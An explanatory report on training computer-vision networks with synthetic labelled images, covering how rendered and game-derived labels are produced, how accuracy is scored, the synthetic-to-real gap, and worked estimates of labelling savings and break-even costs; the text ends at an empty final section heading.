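# Training computer-vision networks on synthetic labelled images for use on real ones: cost savings and the loss of accuracy

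## What is a labelled synthetic image, and how is it used in training?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where they are, and how far away they are. Most such software is now a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights using example images that come with the correct answers, called labels. For most tasks, people produce the labels by hand.

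A synthetic image is a picture made by a computer program instead of a camera. The program's input often already contains the information needed for the label, such as the position of a car in the scene, so the label can be produced with the image at almost no extra cost. However, a network trained on synthetic images often does worse on real photographs than one trained on real ones.

### Labels and training

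In Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, the label for a photograph is a mask, a second image of the same size in which each pixel holds a class, such as road, pedestrian or sky, instead of a colour. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, recorded the scenes from a moving car in 50 cities, most of them German, and annotators labelled 5,000 of the frames pixel by pixel. They used 30 classes, of which the benchmark scores 19, leaving out the rarest. Each mask took more than an hour and a half on average, including quality control. The masks are still not exact. When different annotators labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels.

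Supervised training uses these pairs of photograph and mask. The network takes in the photograph and outputs a probability for each class at every pixel. A loss function measures the mismatch between those probabilities and the mask as a single number. An algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, then computes whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce that number, adjusts all the weights slightly, and moves on to the next batch of images.

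After many passes, the network reproduces the annotators' masks fairly well on the training photographs, but it is useful only if it also labels new photographs well. Cordts and colleagues therefore split their images into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 1,525 for the final test, whose labels they withhold. They split the images by city, so that the test doesn't include streets from the training images.

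A mask is only one kind of label. The common ones are these:

| Label | What it records |
|---|---|
| Class | One name for the whole image |
| Box | A rectangle around each object, with its class |
| Mask | The class of every pixel |
| Depth map | The distance from the camera to the surface at every pixel |
| Keypoints | The positions of named points, such as elbows or the corners of a crate |
| Pose | The position and orientation of an object in space; for people, the arrangement of the joints |

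Labels differ greatly in how hard they are to make. A box around an object needs four numbers. In *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance*, Bay, von Marcard and Fazlija (2025) trained a network to find pallets in a warehouse, and stored each box as the pixel coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners. They also had to decide what counted as a pallet, and left out any that was less than 25% visible in both the real and the synthetic images. Other labels, such as depth and the matching of stereo images, are very hard or impossible to make by hand, according to Nikolenko's (2019) survey of the field, *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*.

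### Scores

For masks the standard score is mean IoU, short for intersection over union. For one class, count over the whole test set the pixels that the network assigned to the class correctly (true positives, TP), those it assigned to the class wrongly (false positives, FP) and those of the class that it missed (false negatives, FN). Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

and the mean over all classes is the score. Suppose a tiny test set has 1,000 pixels, 100 of them pedestrian and 900 road. The network marks 90 pixels as pedestrian and is right about 60. For pedestrian, TP is 60, FP is 30 and FN is 40, so IoU is 60/130, or 46%. For road it is 870/940, or 93%. Mean IoU is 69%. The same output has 93% of all pixels right, so plain pixel accuracy would hide the fact that 40% of the pedestrian is missing. Mean IoU has a weakness of its own, since one pedestrian close to the camera covers more pixels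 than several in the distance. Cordts and colleagues added a second score that weights each object by its size to correct for this.

Detection, the task of putting boxes around objects, uses mean average precision, or mAP. Say the test photographs show four pallets and the detector returns five boxes, each with a confidence value. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. A box is right if its class matches and its IoU with a true box exceeds a set threshold, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) defines it. Go down the list and note two things after each box: precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall, the share of the four pallets found so far. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5. It is 0.75 at a recall of 0.75. (The dip after the third box drops out, because the usual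 calculation takes the best precision at each level of recall.) The detector never finds the fourth pallet, so the rest of the curve counts as zero. Average precision is the area under the curve:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69

With several classes, mAP is the mean of their average precisions.

A lot depends on the threshold. mAP@50 asks for an IoU of 0.5. mAP@50:95 averages the result over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Suppose the second box in the example has the right size, 100 by 100 pixels, but sits 20 pixels too far to the right. It shares 8,000 pixels with the true box out of a union of 12,000, an IoU of 0.67. That passes at four of the thresholds and fails at six, and where it fails, average precision drops to 0.375. If the other two correct boxes fit perfectly, the detector scores 69 on mAP@50 and only 50 on mAP@50:95. It has found the same pallets in both cases.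 (The mAP@50:95 convention comes from COCO, a widely used photograph collection, and *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) notes that work on COCO often writes AP where others write mAP.)

### Synthetic data and its uses

*Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Alan Turing Institute for the Royal Society, found no widely accepted definition of synthetic data. It proposed defining it as data "generated using a purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm" to solve a data science task, which includes simulated bank transactions as well as images.

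Jordon and colleagues single out three uses of synthetic data in machine learning. An organisation that may not share its records, such as a hospital, can release artificial records with similar statistics. A developer can correct a bias by training on data generated without some historical imbalance between groups. Synthetic data can also enlarge a training set or supply it with labels, which is the use this report covers. They remark that privacy is generally not the main concern in this last use, because the synthetic data supplements the real data rather than replacing it.

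Labelled synthetic images are sometimes classed as "data augmentation". Nikolenko reserves that term for techniques that modify real images, but acknowledges that the line is blurry. Flipping or cropping a photograph is augmentation in either usage, and does not produce a synthetic image in the sense used here.

Synthetic images are either rendered or generated. Graphics software renders an image from a description of a three-dimensional scene, and the same description supplies the labels. A generated image comes from a model trained on real images. The simplest way to get a labelled image from a text-to-image model is to write the class name in the prompt and use that name as the label. *Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2022) starts with this method.

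The first synthetic images were rendered, and researchers initially used them mostly to check algorithms. Nikolenko traces synthetic test sets for optical flow, the apparent motion of each point between two frames, back to the late 1980s. Large-scale training began with Kinect, Microsoft's depth camera for the Xbox. For *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images* (2011), Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues took 100,000 body poses from motion-capture recordings, put them on 15 body models and rendered depth images with every pixel labelled by body part. They trained a set of decision trees, not a neural network, on hundreds of thousands of these images. Depth images were relatively easy to simulate because they have no colour or texture, so nobody had to make skin or clothing look right.

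Neural networks for optical flow followed in 2015. Real labels for this task are hard to obtain, and KITTI, a dataset recorded on real roads, had only 194 labelled pairs of frames. In *FlowNet*, Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2015) made 22,872 pairs by sliding pictures of rendered chairs across photographs from Flickr. Networks trained on these unrealistic scenes still gave competitive results on KITTI. In 2016 researchers took street scenes from a commercial video game, which was not made for training networks. In 2022 He and colleagues presented what they called the first study of synthetic images from text-to-image models for image recognition.

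### Ways to combine synthetic and real images

The pallet study by Bay and colleagues compares the usual training arrangements. It used 160 real training photographs and up to 500 rendered images for each rendering style. The real-only baseline is the detector trained on the photographs alone. Synthetic-only training uses the rendered images and no labelled photographs of pallets.

Mixed training uses both synthetic and real images. One method pools the images and draws from the pool without regard to their origin. The other trains on the synthetic images first and then on the real ones, which amounts to synthetic pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The aim is for the network to learn general patterns from the plentiful synthetic images, then correct them using the scarce real ones, which match the conditions of use. Names for the two methods vary. Wachter, Niehaus and Schöning (2025), in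 *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data*, call them "simple mixed" and "fine-tuned", *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection* (2025) uses "mixed" and "sequential", and Bay and colleagues call the second "bridged transfer learning".

A network described as "synthetic-only" may still have been developed with some real images. The detector in the pallet study was trained on the photographs in COCO before it was trained on rendered pallets, so only the last stage was synthetic. Wachter and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, but they used a validation set of real labelled images to pick the best version of each network, including those trained on synthetic images alone, so real labels still had some influence on the result. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, picking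 each version on synthetic images and using real ones only for the test.

### Why the test images must be real

However synthetic images are used in training, the finished network will work on real ones. A test on synthetic images measures only how well the network fits the output of one particular program. Jordon and colleagues recommend that any tool meant for deployment be evaluated on real data, a procedure usually called "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real".

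*SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026), a study of industrial parts, shows that scores on synthetic validation images can be a poor guide to accuracy on real ones. Detectors trained on its two best rendered datasets both reached 99.3 mAP@50 on synthetic validation images, but scored 95.1 and 92.5 on real images. The stricter mAP@50:95 ranked the two correctly on synthetic images, though by less than a point, and did not indicate how far both would fall. The look of the training images is also an unreliable guide. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen text-to-image models from 2022 to 2025 and found that classifiers trained on images from the newer models tended to do worse on real photographs, even though those images looked better.

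Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) also give a mathematical reason in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* Synthetic data doesn't constrain how a classifier labels real images outside the range the generator covers. A flexible enough classifier can therefore be nearly perfect on synthetic images and wrong about almost every uncovered real one. No score computed from synthetic images alone, however many are used, can distinguish it from a good classifier. The paper demonstrates this with 32,200 generated counterparts of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for classification. One classifier had an error rate of at most 0.5% on the synthetic images but 99.25% on the real ones.

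They deliberately searched for a classifier that bad, and ordinary training does not usually produce one. Across a range of normally trained networks, errors on synthetic and real images were positively correlated. A guarantee is also possible if the classifier cannot change its answer abruptly between similar images. The risk then depends on how many real images lie far from any synthetic one. A score on synthetic images therefore gives some information about performance on real ones, but cannot guarantee it on its own.

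A real test set can also give a misleading score if it resembles the training photographs too closely. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (2026) used two test sets of 100 images each. One showed plastic fruit against the same backgrounds as the training photographs, and the other showed real fruit against a new background. Even the detectors trained on real images did much worse on the second set. Bay and colleagues also had a separate test set of unusual pallets, but each of their test sets has only 20 photographs, so a few missed pallets can change the score noticeably.

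The meaning of the synthetic-to-real gap also depends on the test set. Wachter and colleagues test two networks on the same real images, one trained only on real images and the other only on synthetic ones, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference is the accuracy lost by training on synthetic images. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* instead compares one detector's score on synthetic images with its score on real ones, which mixes the loss with any difference in difficulty between the two test sets. This method would give a negative gap for Kinect. Shotton and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 0.731 on 5,000 synthetic test images and 0.914 on 8,808 real frames. The real score was higher partly because the synthetic poses were more extreme and partly because the real frames had labels only for the upper body. They did not report results for a version trained on real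 images, so the accuracy lost by training on rendered images is unknown.

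## How does a renderer produce images with exact labels?

A renderer computes both the image and its labels from a scene description, which lists the shape, material and position of every object, the lights and the camera. SynthRender, the open framework described in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, is a good current example because most of its steps recur in other tools. It runs on top of *BlenderProc* (2019), a set of modules that automate Blender, a free 3D modelling program.

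### Building and rendering the scene

Each object is a mesh, a surface made of small polygons, with a material that sets its colour and how it reflects light. Manufacturers often have design files of their parts. Without them, someone has to model the object by hand or reconstruct it from scans or photographs. Preparing the surroundings also takes work. For *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object Instance Detection* (2019), Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues placed 29 objects in six furnished scenes. An artist rebuilt two from 3D scans of real places, and the team bought three others online and refined them.

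Someone must also record what each object is. *Unity Perception* (Borkman, Crespi and colleagues, 2021) describes a package for the Unity game engine in which users tag each 3D model once with a word such as "chair". The tag then applies to every later image of that chair, and a table converts the words into the class numbers that the network will learn.

The program then places the objects. SynthRender draws a random position and orientation for each part. It accepts them only if at least six of the eight corners of the part's 3D bounding box are in the camera's view and the box doesn't overlap anything already in the scene. After 1,000 failed attempts, it leaves the part out. It can then simulate gravity for up to ten seconds, so that the parts fall and come to rest on each other. Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues also simulated gravity, dropping their objects onto tables, chairs and shelves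 from a height of 5 to 50 cm.

SynthRender lights the scene with three lamps and a panoramic image that surrounds it. It puts the camera at a random point on a sphere around the objects, facing them, and can copy the focal length and other optical properties of the real camera. All these settings vary randomly within limits the user sets (domain randomisation).

Blender then computes the colour image. For the mask, the renderer again works out which surface is in front at each pixel, but writes the object's number instead of a colour. Lighting doesn't affect the number, so an object in deep shadow gets as sharp a mask as one in full light. Users can define such outputs for their own task. The pipeline in *Metric-Guided Synthetic Image Data Rendering for Deep Learning compatible with Agentic AI* (2026) exports two masks with each picture of a laboratory plate, one for the wells and one for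 the plaques in them.

SynthRender stores each frame's colour image, masks, depth, surface normals and poses in a single file, then converts them to the format of COCO or another dataset. Changing the format therefore doesn't require rendering the images again.

### Deriving the labels

An object's 6D pose consists of three numbers for position and three for rotation. The program used it to place the object, so it only has to convert it to the camera's point of view. Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2020), in *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization*, a report on a competition in estimating poses, write the result as a rotation matrix R and a translation vector t. A point x on the object then has the camera coordinates

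(X, Y, Z) = Rx + t

where X runs to the right, Y down and Z away from the camera. For a simple camera without lens distortion, the point appears in column u and row v of the image:

u = f × X/Z + c₁ and v = f × Y/Z + c₂

Here f is the focal length in pixels and (c₁, c₂) is the centre of the image.

Take an image of 640 by 480 pixels with f = 600 and its centre at (320, 240). A crate measures 40 × 20 × 60 cm, and the origin of its own coordinates is in its middle, so one corner lies at (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) in metres. The crate has turned by 90° about the vertical axis, which takes this corner to (0.3, 0.1, −0.2). Its middle is at t = (0.1, 0.2, 2.2). The corner is therefore at (0.4, 0.3, 2.0) in camera coordinates, and

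u = 600 × 0.4/2.0 + 320 = 440

v = 600 × 0.3/2.0 + 240 = 330

Repeating the calculation for the other seven corners shows that the crate covers columns 260 to 440 and rows 265 to 330. A program can get the same box from the mask, without this geometry, by finding the smallest and largest column and row among the pixels with the crate's number.

The depth label at the corner is Z, or 2.00 m. Some datasets instead store the straight-line distance from the camera, which is 2.06 m here, so anyone who combines datasets has to check which one each uses. Optical flow is computed from two frames. If the crate moves 10 cm to the right between them, X rises to 0.5 m and the corner moves to column 470, so the flow there is 30 pixels to the right, with no vertical movement. A surface normal is the direction a surface faces, and can be computed from the mesh or from the depth of neighbouring pixels.

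These labels are exact only if the tool computes them correctly. In *Infinite Photorealistic Worlds using Procedural Generation*, Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues (2023) presented Infinigen, a generator of natural scenes that also runs on Blender. They warn that Blender's own label outputs are by-products of rendering and are often wrong for translucent surfaces, for volumes such as smoke, and where the image is blurred or noisy. For example, if blur mixes an object 2 m away and a wall 6 m away in one pixel, averaging their depths gives 4 m, where there is no surface. Infinigen therefore computes depth and masks from the mesh in a separate step.

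Depth labels can also be wrong when the mesh leaves out surface detail. Video games often put a picture of a rough surface on a flat polygon, so the depth label is flat where the image looks rugged. Infinigen models such detail as real geometry, with polygons smaller than a pixel. An average scene has 16 million polygons.

### Game engines and ray tracing

Game engines mostly use rasterisation. They project each polygon onto the image, much as in the crate example, keep the nearest surface at each pixel and colour it with a formula. This is fast enough for real-time use, but it has to approximate shadows, reflections and light that bounces between objects, which leaves visible errors. Physically based ray tracing instead follows rays of light through the scene as they reflect, refract and scatter. The result can be hard to tell from a photograph, but it is noisy if there are too few rays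 per pixel, and tracing more rays takes longer.

The extra time ray tracing takes depends on the scene and the settings. Without graphics cards, Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues needed 15 seconds per ray-traced image at low quality and 720 at high quality, compared with 3 seconds to draw the same objects onto photographs by rasterisation. A year later, the organisers of the BOP Challenge ray-traced images of 640 by 480 pixels in 1 to 3 seconds each. They used a graphics card, traced just 50 rays per pixel and removed the noise with a separate program. They also replaced a furnished room with an empty cube whose walls had random materials. At that speed, five graphics cards can render 50,000 images overnight.

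Other scenes take longer. The mushroom beds in *A Scalable Pipeline Combining Procedural 3D Graphics and Guided Diffusion* (2025) took about 12 seconds a frame on one workstation graphics card, including masks and depth. Infinigen, with 10,000 samples per pixel, averaged 3.5 hours for one pair of stereo images, though only about an hour of that was spent rendering on the graphics card.

A game engine also suits scenes that have to react to something, such as a car or robot controlled by a program. One example in Liu and David's *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) is CARLA, an open driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robotics simulator, offers both rasterisation and ray tracing. It has the widest range of labels in the comparison by *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, but it depends on Nvidia's Omniverse platform, which is hard to set up.

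| Tool | Rendering | Labels besides boxes and masks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthRender | Ray tracing in Blender | Depth, normals, 6D pose | Industrial parts |
| Infinigen | Ray tracing in Blender | Depth, normals, optical flow | Natural scenes |
| Isaac Sim | Both methods, in Omniverse | Depth, normals, 6D pose, simulated laser scans | Robotics |
| CARLA | Unreal game engine | Depth, 6D pose, simulated laser scans | Driving |
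| Unity Perception, as of 2021 | Unity game engine, ray tracing only on Windows | Keypoints | General |

### Procedural generation

Tools such as SynthRender vary the arrangement of a fixed set of 3D models. A procedural generator also builds the models, using rules and random numbers. Infinigen has 182 generators for terrain, plants, animals, weather and materials, with a total of 1,070 adjustable parameters, although some overlap in effect. Its tree generator, for example, produces a different tree from each random seed. Raistrick, Lipson and colleagues argue that a network can overfit a fixed library more easily, because the same models recur in its training images.

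Rules also determine the layout of a scene. In Infinigen, cacti tend to grow in deserts and trees thin out on mountains, but the rules don't cover subtler patterns, such as plants avoiding shade. The camera sits at about the height of a person or animal, and the program picks the view with the most variation in depth out of ten random ones.

A procedural generator is still limited to what its programmers wrote rules for. The Infinigen team trained a stereo network, which estimates depth from two views, on 30,000 image pairs of natural scenes without any man-made objects. They tested it on ten real indoor images against the same network trained on each of seven other datasets. The Infinigen network had the lowest error of the eight on the only image with a natural object, a plant, but five of the others did better on an image of shelves. Raistrick, Mei and colleagues (2024) extended the system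 to rooms in *Infinigen Indoors*, adding a language for stating constraints and solvers that lay out the rooms and position the objects.

Writing generators by hand is slow, and Infinigen has about 40,000 lines of code. *InfiniDream* (Huang, Chien and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write them from text descriptions. The model finds the most similar Infinigen generator, edits a limited part of its code, then compares renders of the result with the description and revises the code. Ordinary geometry code places the finished object, checking among other things that it is visible, doesn't collide with anything and is properly supported. In tests on 100 objects, 98% of the programs ran, and the results beat those of five other methods on four automatic measures of appearance. Those measures score how well the images match the prompt or a reference picture,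 so they don't show whether a vision network would learn more from them.

### Pasting objects onto photographs

A program can paste objects onto ordinary photographs instead of building scenes, as Fischer and colleagues did with chairs for *FlowNet*. The objects can be renders or cut-outs from other photographs. The program chooses where each one goes, so it can record the mask and box. However, if the background photograph already contains an object of the same class, that object goes unlabelled.

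Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues list the visible faults of such images. The object's shading often doesn't match the background, and the object casts no shadow, picks up no reflected light, and may float in a place where it would never be found. Karsch, Hedau and colleagues (2019), in *Rendering Synthetic Objects into Legacy Photographs*, dealt with most of these faults by building a physical model of the scene from a single photograph, so that perspective, lighting and occlusion match. People in their user study confused the results with real scenes. However, the method needs a small amount of manual annotation for each photograph, which reduces the saving.

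The BOP Challenge report compares simple pasting with full rendering. Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues trained CosyPose, the winning method, on 50,000 ray-traced images per dataset, and again on 50,000 images with the same objects in the same poses, pasted onto photographs. They scored it by the share of objects in real test images whose pose it got right, averaged over several error measures and tolerances.

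| Real test set | Ray-traced scenes | Pasted onto photographs |
|---|---|---|
| T-LESS | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| TUD-L | 68.5% | 49.5% |
| YCB-V | 57.4% | 26.5% |

The two sets differ in lighting, materials and surroundings, so the table doesn't show how much ray tracing alone contributed. The sharp drop in accuracy on T-LESS, whose objects lack surface texture, was partly avoidable. A second pasted set, with random textures on those objects, mostly synthetic backgrounds and twenty times as many images, reached 45.3% there but did no better than the first on the other two test sets.

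### Where exact labels mislead

A label can be exactly right about the scene and still differ from what a person would draw on a photograph of it. This matters because people usually label the real test images.

A renderer labels even objects that nobody could see, such as a distant pedestrian with only five pixels showing between two parked cars. A detector trained on such labels may learn to report objects on very little evidence, and each report counts as an error if the test set's annotators left that object out. The usual remedy is to require that a minimum fraction of the object be visible. Hodaň, Vineet and colleagues first rendered two masks, one of the whole object the camera was pointed at and one of its visible part. They then rendered the colour image, which takes much longer, only if at least 30% of the object was visible. The BOP Challenge tests objects that are at least 10%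 visible, while Bay and colleagues set the minimum at 25% for their pallets. The right minimum for training is probably the one used in the test set.

Partly hidden objects cause a second problem, because a box can be drawn around either the visible part or the whole object. Suppose something hides the part of the crate in the earlier example that lies left of column 368. A box around the visible part is 72 pixels wide, and one around the whole crate is 180. Both are correct, but their IoU is 72/180, or 0.4. A detector that has learned one convention perfectly would therefore miss this crate when scored under the other, even on mAP@50, which requires an IoU of only 0.5. A visibility threshold wouldn't help, since about 40% of the crate is still visible.

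Pose labels have a similar ambiguity. A plain cylinder looks the same after any turn about its axis, yet the scene description stores one particular angle, and a network can't learn to tell it from the others. One of the error measures in the BOP Challenge allows for this:

error = min over S of ( max over x of ‖P̂x − P̄Sx‖ )

P̂ is the estimated pose, P̄ is the true pose, x is a point on the mesh, and S is any rotation that leaves the object looking the same. The measure is the largest distance between corresponding points, using the S that makes this distance smallest. An estimate that differs from the true pose only by such a rotation therefore has no error.

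Labelling rules differ even among real datasets. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerlev, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) compared three collections of street images. Cityscapes has separate boxes for a cyclist and the bicycle, while Waymo and nuImages use a single box for both. Waymo's class "vehicle" covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. If a synthetic dataset defines classes or draws boxes differently from the test set, part of the measured synthetic-to-real gap comes from mismatched labels, and more realistic images won't remove that part.

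Correcting such mismatches usually means finding the patterns by hand, as Liao, Acuna and colleagues (2024) note in *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets*. Kennerlev and colleagues automated the conversion by training a detector on each dataset and using its predictions to translate the labels of the others. In a test with four driving datasets, including the synthetic SHIFT, this improved average precision on the target dataset by up to 4.8 points over semi-supervised methods. With a renderer, it is often simpler to export the labels again under new rules, because the scene is still available. It helps to tag the 3D models finely from the start, because a program can easily merge a rider and a bicycle into one box but can't split "vehicle" into cars and buses if nobody recorded which was which.

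## How much labelling time and money does it save?

Commercial video games already contain detailed cities, but outsiders can't read the scene descriptions that a renderer would use to produce labels. *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to label frames from such games with little human work. The team assigned a class to 98.3% of the pixels in 24,966 frames from Grand Theft Auto V in 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per frame. Labelling the pixels of real street scenes took annotators 60 minutes per image for CamVid, a small collection of frames from driving videos, and 90 minutes per image for Cityscapes.

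### How labels spread through a video game

To draw a frame, a game sends the graphics card meshes, textures (pictures wrapped around the meshes) and shaders (small programs that compute how a surface looks). Richter and colleagues placed a program between the game and the graphics card to record this data for every 40th frame. They then rendered each of these frames again to record which mesh, texture and shader produced each pixel, identified by number. The game assigns new numbers whenever it starts, so they computed a permanent number from each item's content, which let them recognise the same wall or car in frames from different sessions.

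Pixels with the same combination of mesh, texture and shader form a patch, and a combination almost always belongs to a single kind of object. The annotator can therefore assign a class to a patch with one click instead of tracing its outline, and the tool copies the class to every patch with the same combination in all the frames. If a mesh has so far occurred only on cars, the tool also labels other patches with that mesh as cars, whatever their texture. It found 2,295 such rules, which cover 43% of the pixels.

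The first frame was slow to label because it contained many patches, but the work soon sped up. The tool skipped any frame in which it had already labelled at least 97% of the area, and only 333 frames were less than 90% labelled when the annotator reached them. The frames were still varied, since half of the combinations occurred in four frames or fewer.

### The hours saved on CamVid

Richter and colleagues tested the game frames on CamVid, which has 11 classes and 367 training, 100 validation and 233 test images. They trained on batches of four photographs and four game frames, then briefly fine-tuned on photographs alone.

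| CamVid training photographs | Game frames | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| All 367 | None | 65.0 |
| None | All | 43.6 |
| 25% | All | 63.9 |
| 33% | All | 65.2 |
| 50% | All | 66.5 |
| All 367 | All | 68.9 |

With the game frames, a third of the photographs (about 122 of 367) was enough to match the full set. At 60 minutes per photograph, that saves 245 hours of labelling, or 196 hours after subtracting the 49 spent on the game. Richter and colleagues estimate that labelling their frames by the usual methods would have taken at least 12 person-years. That figure describes the speed of their tool but greatly overstates the saving, because the 24,966 frames replaced only 245 photographs.

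Even 196 hours may overstate the saving. The paper doesn't report a result for training on a third of the photographs alone, and frames from the same driving video can look much alike, so the other 245 photographs may have added little. The rise from 65.0 to 68.9 when game frames were added to the full set of photographs is better evidence that the game frames helped.

The synthetic images also helped on KITTI, where the real training set had only 100 images. Mean IoU rose from 59.0 to 61.6. The whole gain came from pedestrians, whose IoU rose from 1.0 to 29.7, while the changes in the other ten classes roughly cancelled out. The test set has 46 images, so the gain could partly be luck.

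### Labelling the game once

With Richter and colleagues' method, new frames can still show unlabelled objects. Angus, ElBalkini and colleagues (2018), in *Unlimited Road-scene Synthetic Annotation (URSA) Dataset*, avoided this problem by labelling the textures in the game's files. They identified 56,540 pieces of surface that matter for road scenes and chose 3,388 viewpoints that show all of them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then classified the pieces in 426 hours. The team recorded drives through the game and rendered each one both normally and with every texture replaced by a solid colour for its class.

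The 426 hours are a fixed cost, however many frames follow. The team rendered 1,355,568 frames in about 63 hours on two PCs, which works out at 1.1 seconds of human labelling per frame. The labels are less reliable than those of an ordinary renderer, though. About seven workers voted on each piece, and in a check against 200 pieces that experts had labelled, the votes were right about 75% of the time. The outlines are therefore exact, but some of the classes are wrong. (Experts labelled the vehicles, pedestrians and animals themselves.)

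Angus and colleagues trained on at most 220,000 game frames and tested on Cityscapes. Their better network reached a mean IoU of 44.9 with all 2,975 training photographs and no game frames. It reached 13.9 with game frames alone, 42.2 after fine-tuning on a quarter of the photographs, and 44.9 after fine-tuning on all of them. The game frames thus allowed a 75% cut in real labels, which the team estimates saves about 3,495 hours, with a loss of 2.7 points. As with CamVid, there is no result for the smaller set of photographs without game frames. The other network did worse with game frames and all the photographs (38.8) than with the photographs alone (41.2), perhaps because it spent far fewer training steps on the photographs.

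A game can also supply some labels automatically. For *Precise Synthetic Image and LiDAR (PreSIL) Dataset for Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Hurl, Czarnecki and Waslander (2019) read the position, size and type of every vehicle and person from functions inside Grand Theft Auto V, and produced more than 50,000 labelled frames. However, they first had to work out how the game stores depth. They also wrote their own laser-scanner simulation, because the game's built-in method treated people as cylinders and missed some vehicles more than about 30 metres away. They saved labelling work but had to do this extra programming, and they don't estimate how much it took.

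### The full cost

Few projects publish a budget. An exception is Hypersim, a dataset of 77,400 ray-traced indoor images from Apple, whose costs Roberts, Ramapuram and colleagues (2020), in *Hypersim*, itemise:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 461 furnished 3D scenes | $6,000 |
| Rendering | $51,000 |
| Labelling the scenes | 369 hours |
| Removing unsuitable views and other manual checks | Under 8 hours |
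| Writing the software | Not given |

The scenes cost only $13 each because the artists sell the same collection to many customers. A company that needs models of its own products or factory can't share the cost. Rendering was expensive, at an average of $0.67 per image, because each image took about 20 minutes on a large cloud machine. Labelling was necessary because the artists had divided the scenes into parts without naming each part's class. It took 48 minutes per scene, or 17 seconds per image.

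Engineers' salaries are missing from the budget and could easily be the largest item. Roberts and colleagues wrote a program to choose camera positions, a system for rendering in the cloud and a tool for labelling meshes. If that work took two engineers half a year, for example, their salaries would probably exceed all the other costs combined.

Licences can also rule out a source. Grand Theft Auto V's publisher lets people use recordings of the game for non-commercial purposes if they meet certain conditions, so a carmaker couldn't train its product on these frames without further permission. The Hypersim team rejected any scene that lacked a royalty-free licence.

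Real labelled images are still needed for testing. CamVid has 333 validation and test photographs, which take 333 hours to label at 60 minutes each. That is more than the 245 hours that the game frames saved on the training set. With these photographs included, the whole collection takes 700 hours to label, and the net saving of 196 hours is 28% of that total.

### The break-even point

Suppose a team plans to replace n labelled photographs with synthetic images. Each photograph would have cost c, including the work of taking it, so the team saves cn. The substitution rate r is the number of synthetic images that raise accuracy as much as one more labelled photograph. The team therefore needs rn synthetic images, each of which costs m. It also pays a fixed cost F for 3D models, software and licences. The test set costs the same either way and drops out. The two options cost the same when

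cn = F + rmn

which gives

n = F / (c − rm)

Below this number, it is cheaper to label photographs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is $20,000, c is $9, m is $0.05 and r is 20. The 20 synthetic images that replace one photograph then cost $1, so n is 20,000/8, or 2,500. At that point, the team pays $22,500 for either 2,500 photographs or 50,000 synthetic images. If it needed 10,000 photographs, it would pay $90,000 for them or $30,000 for the synthetic images to replace them.

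If r is 200 instead of 20, the synthetic images that replace one photograph cost $10. The team then loses $1 on every photograph it replaces, in addition to the fixed cost, so it never breaks even. No team can break even if rm is greater than or equal to c.

The formula also assumes that r stays constant, but each additional synthetic image usually helps less than the one before, so r rises. If accuracy levels off below the target, r becomes infinite. For example, if a team needs 65 and synthetic images alone can't take the network past 60, adding more won't help, even if they are free, and the team has to keep some photographs. Game frames alone left the CamVid network more than 20 points short of its real-only baseline, although Richter and colleagues didn't test whether more frames would have narrowed the gap.

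According to the formula, the project broke even on CamVid only if the unreported programming time was less than 196 hours, or about five working weeks. The limit would be lower if measured in money, because an engineer's hour costs more than an annotator's.

Hypersim fares worse on a single task. Roberts and colleagues pretrained a network on its 59,543 training images and fine-tuned it on NYUv2, a collection with 795 indoor training photographs. In the version of the task with 13 classes, the pretrained network reached a mean IoU of 46.4 with a quarter of the photographs, compared with 45.2 for training on all of them without Hypersim. The rendered images replaced about 596 photographs, or one photograph for about every 100 images. At $0.67 an image, replacing one photograph cost about $67 before any fixed costs. With 40 classes, the network needed half of the photographs rather than a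 quarter.

Fewer rendered images might have worked as well, which would lower this figure. Hypersim also raised accuracy to 51.6 when the network was trained on all the photographs, a gain that NYUv2 alone couldn't provide. The dataset is public, so later users don't pay for the scenes or the rendering. For them, F and m are close to zero, so even a high substitution rate can be worthwhile.

Simpler scenes cost less to render. Each BOP Challenge image takes 1 to 3 seconds, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent if a graphics card costs $1 an hour (an assumed price).

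### What labels cost today

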